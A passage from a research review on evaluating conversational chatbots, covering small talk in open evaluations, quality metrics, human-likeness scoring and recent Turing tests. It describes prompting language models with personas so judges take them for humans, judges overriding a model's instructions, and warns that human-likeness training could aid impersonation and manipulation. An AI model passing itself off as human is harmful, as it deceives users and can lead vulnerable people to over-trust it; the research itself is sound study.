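The definition of small talk may also have inflated the count. Anyone who agrees to fill at least 14 turns with no other aim is, almost by definition, passing the time. Even if two partners had an absorbing discussion of a film, an annotator would have struggled to find a better label on the list than "small talk". The annotators agreed on the main label in 94% of the 100 conversations, but they would have agreed about 90% of the time by chance if each had given the label "small talk" to a random 95% of the conversations (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905).

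The sample was also small and came from a single evaluation. Doğruöz and Skantze call the selection random in their later article for general readers, *How open are the “open-domain” chatbots and do we really need them?*, but they had taken the first 50 conversations of each kind. Google's 100 human conversations came from only 21 volunteers, so a few people's habits could have influenced many of the conversations. These flaws probably don't change the conclusion about Google's data, because a count of 49 out of 50 is so lopsided. It is less certain how far the conclusion holds for other open evaluations.

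Skantze and Doğruöz go beyond their evidence when they say that an open setting also limits the factual content of conversations, because the annotators recorded activities, not topics. In the Alexa Prize, Ram and colleagues found that users talked about 26 topics, with films and television, music and politics among the most common. That range is fairly wide, even if users did much the same thing with each one.

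In 2021 they suggested that developers might call their systems "small talk chatbots". By 2023 they thought this label was wrong too, because even small talk depends on common ground, and they wondered whether chatting with a chatbot for an evaluation was a separate, still unnamed kind of speech event. Archer and colleagues mention a similar case from the linguist Per Linell, a discussion group that people arrange only to record it. Linell counted this as an activity type, though one without settled cultural conventions.

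If that is the right comparison, participants in an open evaluation do share the purpose of producing a conversation for researchers to study. The two Meena conversations that resembled a Turing test fit this description well. The critics' complaint would then be more serious, because a good score might not carry over even to small talk at a bus stop.

### What people bring when they choose the purpose

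Commercial chatbots provide a test of the assumption that people left to themselves won't supply a purpose. ChatGPT users start with an empty text box, much as participants in an open evaluation do, but they usually come because they want something.

In a summary of OpenAI's large 2025 analysis of ChatGPT messages, the United Nations University reports that practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of use, with tutoring alone at about 10%. OpenAI's newer data show a similar pattern. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, puts practical advice at 28.1% and coding help at 4.6%. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, reports that users seek information in one message in five.

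Advice, writing and information therefore make up about 70% of the messages. Even if all the rest were small talk, which it plainly isn't, small talk would be less than a third of use, compared with 88% of the Meena conversations. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI classifies messages and Doğruöz and Skantze classified whole conversations, but the gap is too large for this difference to explain much of it.

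Researchers outside OpenAI have also found a wide spread of uses. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* drew on a panel of Americans who shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. It sorted 3.4 million conversations into 28 subjects, of which health was the largest at one in ten. The subjects don't show what people were doing, since a conversation about health could involve looking up a dose or talking over a frightening diagnosis. The panel members also volunteered, so they may not be typical.

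The timing of the conversations is more useful here than the list of subjects. Questions about schoolwork climbed in late August and fell by half over the winter break. Work questions peaked mid-morning. Health questions peaked at around five and six o'clock, when about one conversation in eight was about health. Skantze and Doğruöz claimed that variety in talk comes from variety in people's situations, and these patterns are close to what they would have predicted.

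OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users bring a broader range of tasks to ChatGPT over time, which suggests that they also find more purposes for it. For work alone, OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) tracks 165 activities, from preparing teaching materials to analysing business data. That number partly reflects how finely the classification divides work, so it isn't a count of different kinds of conversation.

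This evidence supports the second premise of the argument but complicates the paradox. People with a reason to talk can create the common ground they need by stating that reason in their first message, so an empty text box doesn't by itself make conversation narrow. In linguistics, Archer and colleagues make a similar point about human conversation, that participants can shape the context through what they say as well as respond to it. The paradox seems to apply mainly to people who are talking because a researcher asked them to. Skantze and Doğruöz also expected that developers would do better to build many specialised agents than one general chatbot, but ChatGPT users now bring all these purposes to the same assistant.

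Surveys suggest that the figures from ChatGPT may understate social use. Gizmodo compared OpenAI's estimate that about 2% of messages involved using the chatbot as a therapist or friend with a finding by the non-profit Common Sense Media that about one in three teenagers use AI chatbots for social interaction and relationships. Both figures could be right, since OpenAI's is a share of messages, not of people. If a third of users sent 6% of their messages in these ways, those messages would make up 2% of the total. The survey also covered AI chatbots in general, including products people choose for company.

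But more social use wouldn't necessarily mean more small talk. Someone who tells a chatbot about a break-up is talking about problems or relationships, and Doğruöz and Skantze class both as involving talk. The more people use chatbots this way, the less an evaluation based on small talk resembles actual use.

### Small talk as a first test

A defender of open evaluations could accept most of this and still argue that small talk is a sensible place to begin. Strangers usually start with it, and a chatbot that can't keep it up for ten minutes seems unlikely to cope with an argument or bad news. Doğruöz and Skantze themselves say that modelling small talk is "not less meaningful" than modelling other speech events. They mention a virtual estate agent from 2000 whose designers explored using small talk to build rapport before discussing business. In 2020 the test could also still distinguish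 between chatbots, because most of them were poor at small talk.

But small talk is a lenient test, so failing it is much more informative than passing it. Goldsmith and Baxter found that it was the least involving kind of conversation. Doğruöz and Skantze point out that people making small talk can jump from one topic to another and will politely overlook an occasional remark that doesn't fit. If a chatbot forgets what its partner wrote six turns earlier, that may not matter when they are chatting about pets, but it will when they are arranging where to meet.

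A chatbot may not need to be good at small talk before it can do other things. Skantze and Doğruöz noted in 2023 that ChatGPT refused to make small talk. When asked for its favourite sport, it replied that as a language model it couldn't have one. It would presumably have done badly in an open evaluation like Meena's, yet people were already using it to answer questions and help them write text and code.

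## The case for measuring specific qualities instead of human-likeness

Even if open conversation mostly produces small talk, the question researchers ask judges may be a bigger problem. On this view, people can keep chatting without a purpose, but researchers should ask about specific qualities, such as whether the partner listened, contradicted itself or was enjoyable to talk to, instead of how human it seemed.

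### Good company that doesn't seem human

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) compared 28 versions of a chatbot with people. Crowd workers chatted for six turns with either one of the versions or another worker, and didn't know which. The conversations weren't completely open, because each partner had a short invented biography and workers were told to get to know each other. More than 100 workers evaluated each version.

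Afterwards, the workers answered eight questions, most of them on a four-point scale. Six were about specific qualities: repetition, interest, making sense, fluency, listening and curiosity about the other person. The other two were overall judgments of engagingness ("How much did you enjoy talking to this user?") and human-likeness, which workers rated from "definitely a bot" (1) to "definitely a human" (4). See and colleagues then adjusted the scores because some workers rate more harshly than others.

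| Partner | Enjoyment | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.04 | 3.35 |
| Chatbot that avoids repetition and asks many questions | 2.99 | 2.35 |
| Chatbot that only avoids repetition | 2.82 | 2.40 |
| Unmodified chatbot | 2.29 | 1.71 |

Stopping the chatbot from repeating itself greatly improved its scores for both enjoyment and human-likeness. See and colleagues then made it ask a question in about 66% of its replies, compared with 29% in human conversations from the same collection. Workers enjoyed talking to it more, but its human-likeness score went from 2.40 to 2.35, a drop too small to be meaningful. No version scored above 2.62 for human-likeness.

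Engagingness and human-likeness are therefore poor proxies for each other when comparing good chatbots. A developer who tracked only human-likeness would have thought the extra questions useless, and might have concluded from enjoyment alone that the chatbot had caught up with people. Either measure can identify a very bad chatbot, since the versions that produced nonsense did poorly on both.

The near tie in enjoyment is less certain than the gap in human-likeness. Before See and colleagues adjusted the scores, people led on enjoyment by 0.24 points (3.31 to 3.07), almost five times the adjusted gap. The gap in human-likeness was about one point both before and after the adjustment.

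The task may also have limited how much anyone could enjoy the conversation. See and colleagues suspected that workers who rated interest were partly rating the task as well as their partner. Workers gave similar ratings to a version of the chatbot that used rarer words (2.94) and one that only avoided repetition (2.84). When other judges compared conversations with the two versions side by side, they found the one with rarer words more interesting 75.5% of the time. If a dull task compresses enjoyment ratings in the same way, people and chatbots will look more alike than they are, and asking about enjoyment instead of human-likeness won't fix that.

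Workers also don't always answer the specific question researchers ask. See and colleagues made one version of their chatbot keep more closely to its partner's last message. They read 100 examples themselves and judged it less likely to ignore the user, but workers rated it a slightly worse listener. It also used more unusual words and made less sense, which the researchers think put workers off.

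### Labelling what the chatbot did

Judges' general impressions can interfere less if the judges don't rate anything. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) asked annotators yes-or-no questions about each of a chatbot's messages. In one pilot chat, the chatbot Blender2 wrote that it hadn't been to church in a long time, and in its next message that it had probably never been to a church service. Under the paper's method, ABC-Eval, an annotator would mark the later message as a self-contradiction.

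ABC-Eval began with 16 such labels, including insults, factual errors, lapses of common sense, empathy, and ignoring what the user just wrote. A chatbot's score for each label is the share of its messages that receive it. In the first pilot, annotators had to keep too many labels in mind at once, and their agreement was very low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.18). Finch and colleagues then split the labels into tasks of one to four labels each. Among annotators with a graduate education, agreement rose from 0.39 to 0.50.

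Annotators in the main study also trained on three prepared conversations for each task and received an explanation of their mistakes after each one. They could continue only if they made at most one or two mistakes on the third, depending on the task.

In the main study, undergraduates held 400 conversations with four chatbots. The conversations were still open-ended, with no set topic and about 30 messages in each. Annotators then applied ABC-Eval and three better-known methods: rating each message, rating the whole conversation, and comparing two conversations side by side. A second annotator repeated the work on 100 of the conversations. Annotators agreed more on most of the ABC-Eval labels than on most of the ratings and comparisons.

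The labels also distinguished the chatbots better. Of the six possible pairs of the four chatbots, five differed significantly in their rate of self-contradiction, while only one differed significantly when judges chose the better conversation. Part of this advantage may come from the statistics, though. Each conversation yields about 15 labeled chatbot messages but only one overall verdict, and the test seems to treat messages from the same conversation as independent, which would exaggerate the evidence.

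A more persuasive result is that the labels predicted the students' own ratings of their conversations better than the other methods did. Emotional understanding, relevance, consistency and common sense mattered most, while showing knowledge mattered little. Developers can act on a finding like this more easily than on judges' preference for another chatbot.

But even the final, shorter set of labels took a median of 15 minutes per conversation, compared with less than 3 minutes for overall ratings. Finch and colleagues think overall ratings may still be the most efficient way to measure overall quality, and they recommend using ABC-Eval alongside them.

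The ABC-Eval study also labelled only the chatbots' messages, so it has no human baseline. The chatbots ignored the user in about 10% of their messages and violated common sense in 15–20%. Readers can't tell how bad the first figure is without knowing how often people ignore each other in the same kind of chat. Researchers could label human conversations in the same way, and would have to do so before using ABC-Eval to compare chatbots with people.

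The annotators are also outsiders who only read the conversation. In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup* (Liu, Lange and colleagues, 2023), experts reassessed 60 conversations in which participants had marked the replies they found appropriate. Agreement between experts and participants was only moderate, at 0.44 to 0.51. Participants know better than outsiders whether a reply answered what they meant, though an outsider can still spot a contradiction about going to church.

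### Asking the person who had the conversation

Ji and colleagues have participants judge the chatbot themselves. Each crowd worker sends it at least ten messages, then rates from 0 to 100 how much they agree with each of seven statements. These cover whether the conversation was interesting or fun, whether the chatbot was consistent, fluent, repetitive or on topic, and whether it was obviously a chatbot.

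People use such a scale differently, so Ji and colleagues convert each rating into a distance from that worker's own average:

*z* = (rating − worker's mean) / worker's standard deviation

For example, a generous worker who averages 70 and a strict one who averages 40 might both have a standard deviation of 10. An 80 from the generous worker then counts the same as a 50 from the strict one, because each is one standard deviation above that worker's average.

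The method also has an unusual check for careless workers. Each worker talks with six chatbots, one of which Ji and colleagues have deliberately broken. The broken chatbot picks replies at random from old conversations and replaces some of their words. If a worker doesn't rate this chatbot significantly lower than the rest, the researchers discard all of that worker's ratings. About 30% of workers failed the check in the first run and 44% in the second.

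Ji and colleagues ran the experiment twice on ten chatbots, and the overall scores correlated at 0.969. The correlation was between 0.90 and 0.96 for six of the seven statements, but only 0.646 for the statement about being obviously a chatbot. That statement was again the least repeatable in a third run, at 0.715. A narrow spread of scores doesn't seem to explain this, since the chatbots' fluency scores were even closer together and far more repeatable. A correlation based on ten chatbots is imprecise, but these results support the view that human-likeness is worse to ask about than fluency or fun.

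Ji and colleagues regard reliability as the difficulty with live evaluation. They call it "highly valid" because it needs no reference replies and the judge knows everything said so far. These are advantages over static evaluation, but Skantze and Doğruöz would deny that they are enough for validity, because the participants still have no purpose in talking.

In the third run, workers received a topic taken from the chatbot's invented biography instead of choosing one. The chatbots' scores correlated at 0.984 with those from the first run, so the ranking evidently doesn't depend much on who picks the topic. This doesn't answer the critics, because they object to the activity, which was the same in both runs.

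### Five methods and no overall winner

After choosing a question, a researcher still has to decide how to ask it. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) tested five methods on versions of BlenderBot. In four of them, workers either chose between two versions or rated one at a time, and judged either each reply or the whole conversation. The fifth compared self-chats, in which a model talks to itself. One pair of versions differed in reply length, another in model size, and the third in whether the model had received additional training on dialogue.

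For questions about preference, the table shows the percentage of comparisons won by the version the researchers expected to be better. For methods in which workers rated one version at a time, the researchers calculated an equivalent percentage from the ratings.

| Method | Longer replies | Larger model | Trained on dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two replies at each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
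| Comparing two whole conversations | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Comparing two self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Rating one version's replies | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rating one version's whole conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |

A different method does best in each column. Smith and colleagues suggest that differences in length are easiest to see when whole conversations are compared side by side. Nonsensical replies, which were more common without the dialogue training, may be most obvious to someone taking part in the conversation.

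These rankings of methods assume that the researchers were right about which version was better. Liu and colleagues avoid that assumption in their own study because researchers often don't know in advance. A method that only rewarded long replies would rank very high in the first column. In the second, the versions may have been too similar for any method to separate reliably. Smith and colleagues' conclusion that no method is always best is still reasonable, but their results are weaker evidence about which method to use in a given situation.

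Smith and colleagues' experiment also produced some evidence that the choice of question isn't the problem. When workers compared two replies at each turn, it made little difference whether they were asked to pick the one they preferred, the more human one or the more interesting one. The version with longer replies won 63%, 63% and 68% of the time, respectively. The researchers don't know why the figures were so similar. Both replies came from machines, so perhaps workers took "more human" to mean "better".

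The wording of the question mattered more when judges read whole conversations. They preferred the version with dialogue training 70% of the time, but thought it sounded more human only 54% of the time. See and colleagues, who included real people in their comparison, found an even wider gap. Changing the question therefore changes the result in some designs and hardly at all in others.

### Turning human-likeness into a score

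Researchers could also keep human-likeness and break it down into specific traits. *HAL* does this with transcripts from Turing test experiments, using 557 games in which the same interrogator talked with a person and a machine. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, read both conversations in each game, guessed which partner was human and gave its reasons. HAL's developers grouped the 2,735 reasons into 32 traits. GPT-5 then rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on every trait, and a statistical model found the weights that best separated people from machines. The developers kept the 16 traits with the largest weights:

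score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*a*₁₆ + *b*

Each *a* is a rating, each *w* is the weight for that trait, and *b* is a constant. A conversation with a score above zero counts as human. This rule was right about 77% of the time on conversations held back for testing.

Keeping replies brief and casual has the largest weight, 1.37. Small typos and informal grammar have a weight of 0.71, and showing impatience and ending the chat quickly has a weight of 0.26. Asking natural follow-up questions and using playful humour have negative weights, −0.43 and −0.31. A chatbot could therefore raise its score by being curt and asking fewer questions, although See and colleagues had made their chatbot more enjoyable by having it ask more.

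The negative weight on follow-up questions reflects what that trait adds once the other 15 are taken into account, so it doesn't mean that people ask fewer of them than machines. HAL's developers acknowledge that this makes single weights hard to interpret. But training a chatbot to maximise the score still rewards brevity and penalises follow-up questions.

The developers also tried the score on 146 medical conversations, half with human actors playing patients and half with a chatbot in that role. In a random pair with one conversation from each half, the human one scores higher about 91% of the time. The score therefore still ranked the conversations well, but its values were too low for the human patients, who averaged −1.66, which the formula translates into a 16% probability of being human. People playing patients don't write like people in a Turing test, and emojis and typos are a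 poor guide to whether a patient is human.

The score can also serve as a training target. In the side-by-side chats described earlier, people played a doctor and a chatbot played the patient. Participants picked a model trained on the score as the more human one in 62% of its comparisons, against 54% for the original model and 34% for GPT-4o-mini. With just over 200 comparisons per model, the eight-point improvement is about the size of the margin of error. Participants didn't say which patient they preferred talking to, so the result doesn't show whether the training made the model more engaging.

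Automatic scores for anthropomorphism can also differ from users' impressions. *Comparing Automatic Metrics with Human Perceptions*, a pilot study, found a poor match between the two for three chatbots it built from language models. Three chatbots are far too few to rule out automatic scoring, but a developer would be unwise to rely on such a score without first checking it against users' impressions.

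### Whether anyone wants a human-like chatbot

If people don't want chatbots to seem human, a better measure of human-likeness won't help much. In *What Makes a Good Conversation?* (2019), Clark, Doyle and colleagues interviewed 17 students and staff at a university for about 40 minutes each. Participants first described what they valued in conversation with people, then considered the same qualities in a conversational agent such as Siri or Alexa.

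Participants used the same words for people and agents but meant different things by them. Trusting a person meant being able to share something personal, whereas trusting an agent meant that their data was secure. A good human listener showed interest, while an agent listened well if it recognised their speech the first time. Common ground with an agent meant personalisation, where it remembered the user's tastes, and one participant said she would be "quite upset" to think she had common ground with a computer. Most saw agents as tools and couldn't see why they would want to befriend one, though some made exceptions for people who were isolated or had mental health problems.

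Measuring specific qualities is also harder when a judge knows that one partner is a machine. She may rate its listening by a different standard from the one she applies to people, and then the two scores won't be comparable. See and colleagues partly avoided this problem because their workers didn't know what they were talking to.

The interviews are weaker evidence about what people want now. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that participants were thinking of the voice assistants they knew, which could do little more than answer short requests. Common Sense Media's more recent survey of teenagers' social use of chatbots suggests that many people no longer think of them only as tools. But these teenagers may want a chatbot that is more patient and available than people often are, rather than one that seems human.

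The worries have become more serious as the technology has improved. HAL's developers warn that their method could help someone train models for deception, impersonation or manipulation, and say there is no direct way to prevent deliberate misuse. A chatbot could also mislead people even if nobody intended it to. In the 2026 survey on emotional support described earlier, users' ratings of empathy and human-likeness reflected a single impression. If sounding human is enough to make a chatbot seem caring, lonely or distressed users may rely on its advice more than they should. This risk is plausible, but the survey didn't test whether it happens.

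Defenders of human-likeness reply that some uses depend on it. Clark and colleagues describe earlier research in which an agent's small talk led some users to trust it more, and in which talking to a robot about personal matters made people feel less lonely. But these benefits come from social conversation, and a user might get them while knowing that the partner is a machine and finding it nothing like a person.

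The case for measuring human-likeness is stronger when a chatbot has to stand in for a person. *HAL* lists role-play, communication training and simulated patients among the uses for a human-like model. A medical student who practises on a chatbot will later talk to real patients, so it matters whether the chatbot responds as they would. HAL's developers scored medical conversations from a 2025 study by Haut and colleagues, who reported that an AI patient improved people's conversations about advanced cancer. The AI patient averaged −4.68 on the human-likeness score, far below the actors, so it evidently didn't have to pass for a person to be useful, though a more realistic one might have helped more.

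Even for this use, a general human-likeness score would be the wrong target. A simulated patient should talk like someone who has just heard a frightening diagnosis, but a model trained to sound like a player in a Turing test might learn to be brief, casual and slightly impatient.

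## The case that passing as human depends on the judges too

A chatbot that passes for a person in a casual chat might fail as a simulated patient, because its judges would expect something different. Some researchers conclude from cases like this that whether a chatbot passes as human depends on who judges it and whom it has to imitate, as well as on the chatbot itself. Most of the evidence comes from modern Turing tests, including some that researchers ran mainly to find out what the machines could do.

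### Models that pass with the right prompt

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes the best-known of these experiments, first reported in 2025. Each judge chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen. Both partners tried to seem human, and after at most five minutes the judge had to say which one was the person. The participants were 126 psychology students and, in a separate experiment, 158 paid online workers. Each played four rounds as a judge and four as the human partner.

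Jones and Bergen gave some language models only a short prompt, which told them to convince the judge that they were human and supplied background such as recent news. For others, they added the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. The table shows how often judges took each machine for the human. Guessing would produce 50%.

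| Machine | Student judges | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Across both groups, judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over a real person 73% of the time. This is significantly more than half, so the result doesn't depend on a failure to find a difference.

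Judges picked this version of GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, but they would have picked it only about half the time if they couldn't tell it from a person. They had evidently noticed something that separated the machine from the people and taken it as a sign of being human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a partner fits the judge's "internal model" of people, or how badly it fits the judge's idea of AI. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude or sarcastic.

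The persona made a large difference. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, even though its prompt told it that it was in a Turing test. Jones and Bergen had also chosen the persona and the two models after trying five prompts and seven models, so the pass rates show what a well-chosen combination can do. They argue that relying on a prompt doesn't undermine the result, since every AI system needs instructions of some kind. That seems fair, but the 73% pass rate is for GPT-4.5 playing a particular character.

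Every machine also did better with the online workers than with the students, by 6 to 21 percentage points. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students had more common ground and could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. But the students did better with nearly every line of questioning, including ones unrelated to campus life. The human partners differed too, because students judged other students and workers judged other workers. The workers may have been poorer judges or may have seemed less human to one another, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

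Judges' tactics were often poor. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their purpose was to find the machine, so even a clear purpose evidently doesn't always get strangers past small talk. Judges were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried to override the machine's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore everything it had been told. Few judges did this, though, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

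### Shorter games, longer games and a contrary result

An earlier, far larger game had produced a lower pass rate. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) attracted more than 1.5 million players in a month. Each player chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot, in messages of up to 100 characters, and then guessed which it was. Players were right 68% of the time overall, 73% when the partner was a person and 60% when it was a bot.

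To pass in a game with one partner, bots have to be called human as often as real people are. In the 2023 games that Jannai and colleagues report, players called 40% of bots and 73% of people human, so the bots were some way from passing, even in two minutes. Jannai and colleagues describe the 60% of bots that players identified correctly as "not much higher than chance", but that comparison leaves out how often players called real people human.

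The game also gave an early sign that judges can look for the wrong things. Jannai and colleagues had told some of their bots to make spelling mistakes. In 26,000 chats with bots in which somebody commented on spelling, players correctly identified the bot only 54.7% of the time. They probably saw a mistake and concluded that their partner was human.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got a very different result from Jones and Bergen. They followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could, with the players in separate rooms at a university and no time limit. Judges mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the person in only 1 of 37 games. In another 37 games, a man pretended to be a woman, as in Turing's original version, and he fooled the judges in 21, which is the baseline Turing set for the machine.

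Temtsin and colleagues suspect that other researchers' models passed because the time limits were short. Their own games against the machine averaged 14 minutes, but in their data, the length of a game didn't predict whether the judge was right. Jones and Bergen also ran a 15-minute version with online workers, in which judges took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time and Llama 56% of the time, both with the persona. Llama had scored 65% with online workers in five-minute games, so the extra time may have helped judges a little, although the nine-point drop is within the margin of error.

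The model and its prompt are a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo was older than the models that passed, and Temtsin and colleagues told it to answer in formal language while making frequent grammatical errors. Their judges weren't experts either, since the researchers excluded people from computer science and philosophy. Judges matter most when the imitation is good, because a poor one can fail with almost any judge.

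### Finnish judges and colloquial Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested the relational view by running the Turing test in Finland. They predicted that a model would do worse there than in the United States because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written standard, and Finns use AI a lot and so might recognise its style.

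In each of 36 games, a judge typed questions to both another participant and ChatGPT 5.2, and saw their two answers to each question together. Judges had to ask at least three questions but had no time limit. Segersven and Henttonen didn't want their own skill at writing prompts to affect the result, so they described the experiment to the model and asked it to write the prompt. It wrote instructions to play a Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes casually, uses everyday expressions and sometimes leaves sentences incomplete. The researchers added only that each answer should be about as long as the human one, so that judges couldn't identify the model by length.

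They scored the judges with the identification ratio, a measure from sociology:

IR = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

A judge who chose the lowest of four confidence levels counts as undecided. The ratio is 1 if every judge is right, 0 if as many are right as wrong, and negative if more are wrong than right. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the ratio was (17 − 16) / 36 = 0.03.

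The model passed by the standard Segersven and Henttonen had set in advance. But with only 36 games, the 95% margin is about 0.33 either way. The true ratio could be as high as 0.36, which would mean judges were right about 68% of the time if none were undecided. The experiment did not support the prediction that Finnish judges would do better than chance, but it was too small to show that they can't.

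The judges' reasons are more revealing than the final score. After each of 178 questions, judges picked the answer they thought was human and explained why. When they relied on language, such as slang, grammar or typing errors, they did significantly worse than chance, with a ratio of −0.35. Judges mentioned colloquial Finnish in 23 explanations, always as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. In most of these cases, the model had written the colloquial answer.

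Judges did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories or tastes (0.14), and when they used their knowledge of AI's limits (0.29, though narrowly missing statistical significance). The judges' stated reasons may not be their real ones, and the two researchers initially disagreed about how to classify 39% of the explanations. But classification errors are unlikely to explain a result of two right and 15 wrong.

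### Passing as a member of a group

Segersven and Henttonen interpret these results through two decades of sociological research that has used imitation games to study groups of people. In these games, an outsider answers questions as if they belonged to a group while real members try to spot the impostor. In one study, second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Judges succeed when they are better at recognising a fellow member than the outsider is at sounding like one.

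On this reading, a Turing test measures whether a machine can come across as a credible member of a particular social world, rather than whether it has a general ability to think. People normally become credible members by taking part for years, and a model could pass in one world and fail in another. Segersven and Henttonen mention a test among rock climbers, published in 2025, in which a language model handled climbers' slang and factual knowledge well but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. The climbing test presumably used an older model, so the contrast with Finland may not be entirely due to the group.

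Segersven and Henttonen think their account makes passing the Turing test more impressive than its critics allow, because fluent conversation takes a lot of tacit knowledge. The Finnish result doesn't fit this well. The model gained an advantage by writing more colloquially than many of the Finns it competed with, and judges rejected Finns for not sounding Finnish enough. The model had matched the judges' idea of how people write in such a test, which differed from how the human participants wrote.

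This reverses the pattern in earlier games between people, where language was the most reliable way to catch an impostor. Human outsiders tend to get a group's way of talking slightly wrong, but a language model is unusually good at imitating it. Segersven and Henttonen therefore include the judges' understanding of AI among the factors that determine the outcome, along with the model's competence, its prompt and the group's shared signs of membership.

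### What the text contains and what judges notice

If judges can't tell a machine from a person, the two may write alike, or the judges may be missing differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) set out to separate these possibilities in *Beyond pass or fail*. They collected people's and two models' answers to questions about short stories in which a character might be lying or being ironic. They kept only correct answers so that judges couldn't identify a machine by its mistakes.

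Each of 3,824 people then read one story with two answers, one by a person and one by a model. Some had to pick out the human answer and others the AI answer. Zhao and colleagues measured their success with d′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure of how well someone can tell two things apart:

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

For judges looking for the human answer, the hit rate is how often they say "the first one" when the human answer comes first. The false-alarm rate is how often they say it when the human answer comes second. The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.67 and 25% becomes −0.67. Judges with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25% have a d′ of about 1.35. Judges who always say "the first one" have equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is zero.

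Zhao and colleagues also had the models act as judges, with GPT-4 judging the answers written by GPT-4, and GPT-5 those by GPT-5.

| Judges and task | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People, finding the human answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| People, finding the AI answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| The model, finding the human answer | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| The model, finding the AI answer | 0.79 | 2.09 |

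People trying to pick out the human answer did little better than chance against GPT-5, while GPT-5 did very well at the same task. Even a faultless judge would have scored only about 2.56, because of how Zhao and colleagues corrected for perfect scores with eight judgments for each pair of answers and task.

The researchers used a simple statistical classifier to test how well the answers alone showed which one came from a person. It compared the two answers on 12 features, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, and was right 98.3% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5. GPT-5's answers were therefore closer to people's than GPT-4's, but most of the difference remained, and the human judges weren't using it.

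One reason may be that the judges' rules of thumb were out of date. GPT-4 wrote much longer answers than people, and judges sensibly treated length as a sign of AI. They kept relying on length with GPT-5, even though its answers weren't longer than people's and differed instead in having denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. People who often used chatbots were better at identifying GPT-5's answer and paid more attention to the features that distinguished it. But they were no better at identifying the human answer, and Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage for frequent users.

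The comparison with the classifier is a little unfair to people, because the classifier had learned from labelled examples, while each person saw a single pair and got no practice. Its success shows that the information was in the text, but people might have learned to use it too. A failure would not have shown that the information was missing, because the answers might still have differed in some way that the classifier's 12 features didn't capture.

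The two rows for people may be the best evidence that passing depends on the judge. Each pair contained one human answer and one AI answer, so identifying one identifies the other. Yet the same kind of judges, reading the same GPT-5 answers, scored 0.27 when asked to find the human and 0.77 when asked to find the AI. Turing tests usually ask judges to find the human. Asking them to find the machine instead might lower some pass rates without any change to the machines.

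All of this concerns single answers to stories, not conversations. Judges couldn't ask a follow-up question, and Zhao and colleagues hadn't told the models to imitate people. A prompt like the Finnish one, with its casual style and incomplete sentences, would presumably remove some of the clues the classifier used. *HAL* suggests that it wouldn't remove them all, because its scoring rule could usually tell people from machines that had been trying to pass. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) has turned pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games into a standard test for automated judges, so researchers can ask Zhao and colleagues' question about real dialogue.

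GPT-5's success doesn't mean that AI models are good judges in general, because it was reading answers by the same model, which it may find unusually easy to recognise. *Human or Machine?* found off-the-shelf models unreliable at judging recorded speech.

### Friends as judges, and rooms without an interrogator

Researchers can also change who the judges are. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) propose a Personal Imitation Game, in which the impostor has to pass as one particular person and the judge knows that person. They began with ten groups of three people who knew one another well. In each round, one member chatted with the other two and had to work out which was the real target and which was the imitator. Judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds.

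The researchers then built an AI version of their lead author. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, his personality test results, a short autobiography and relevant extracts from an archive of more than 434,000 messages. The judges were friends who had known him for between 2 and 13 years, and they didn't know that an AI was playing. In 7 of 10 rounds they chose the AI over a human friend who was imitating him, and in 13 of 20 they chose the real man over the AI. Neither these results nor the human baseline differs significantly from chance, so the study doesn't show how the AI ranks against the friends or the man himself.

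Its design is more informative than its scores. Everyone had to discuss a set scenario, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules discouraged personal questions because a judge could have ended the game by asking "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" These restrictions are reasonable for a game, but they keep judges from using most of their personal common ground, which is the main advantage a friend has over a stranger.

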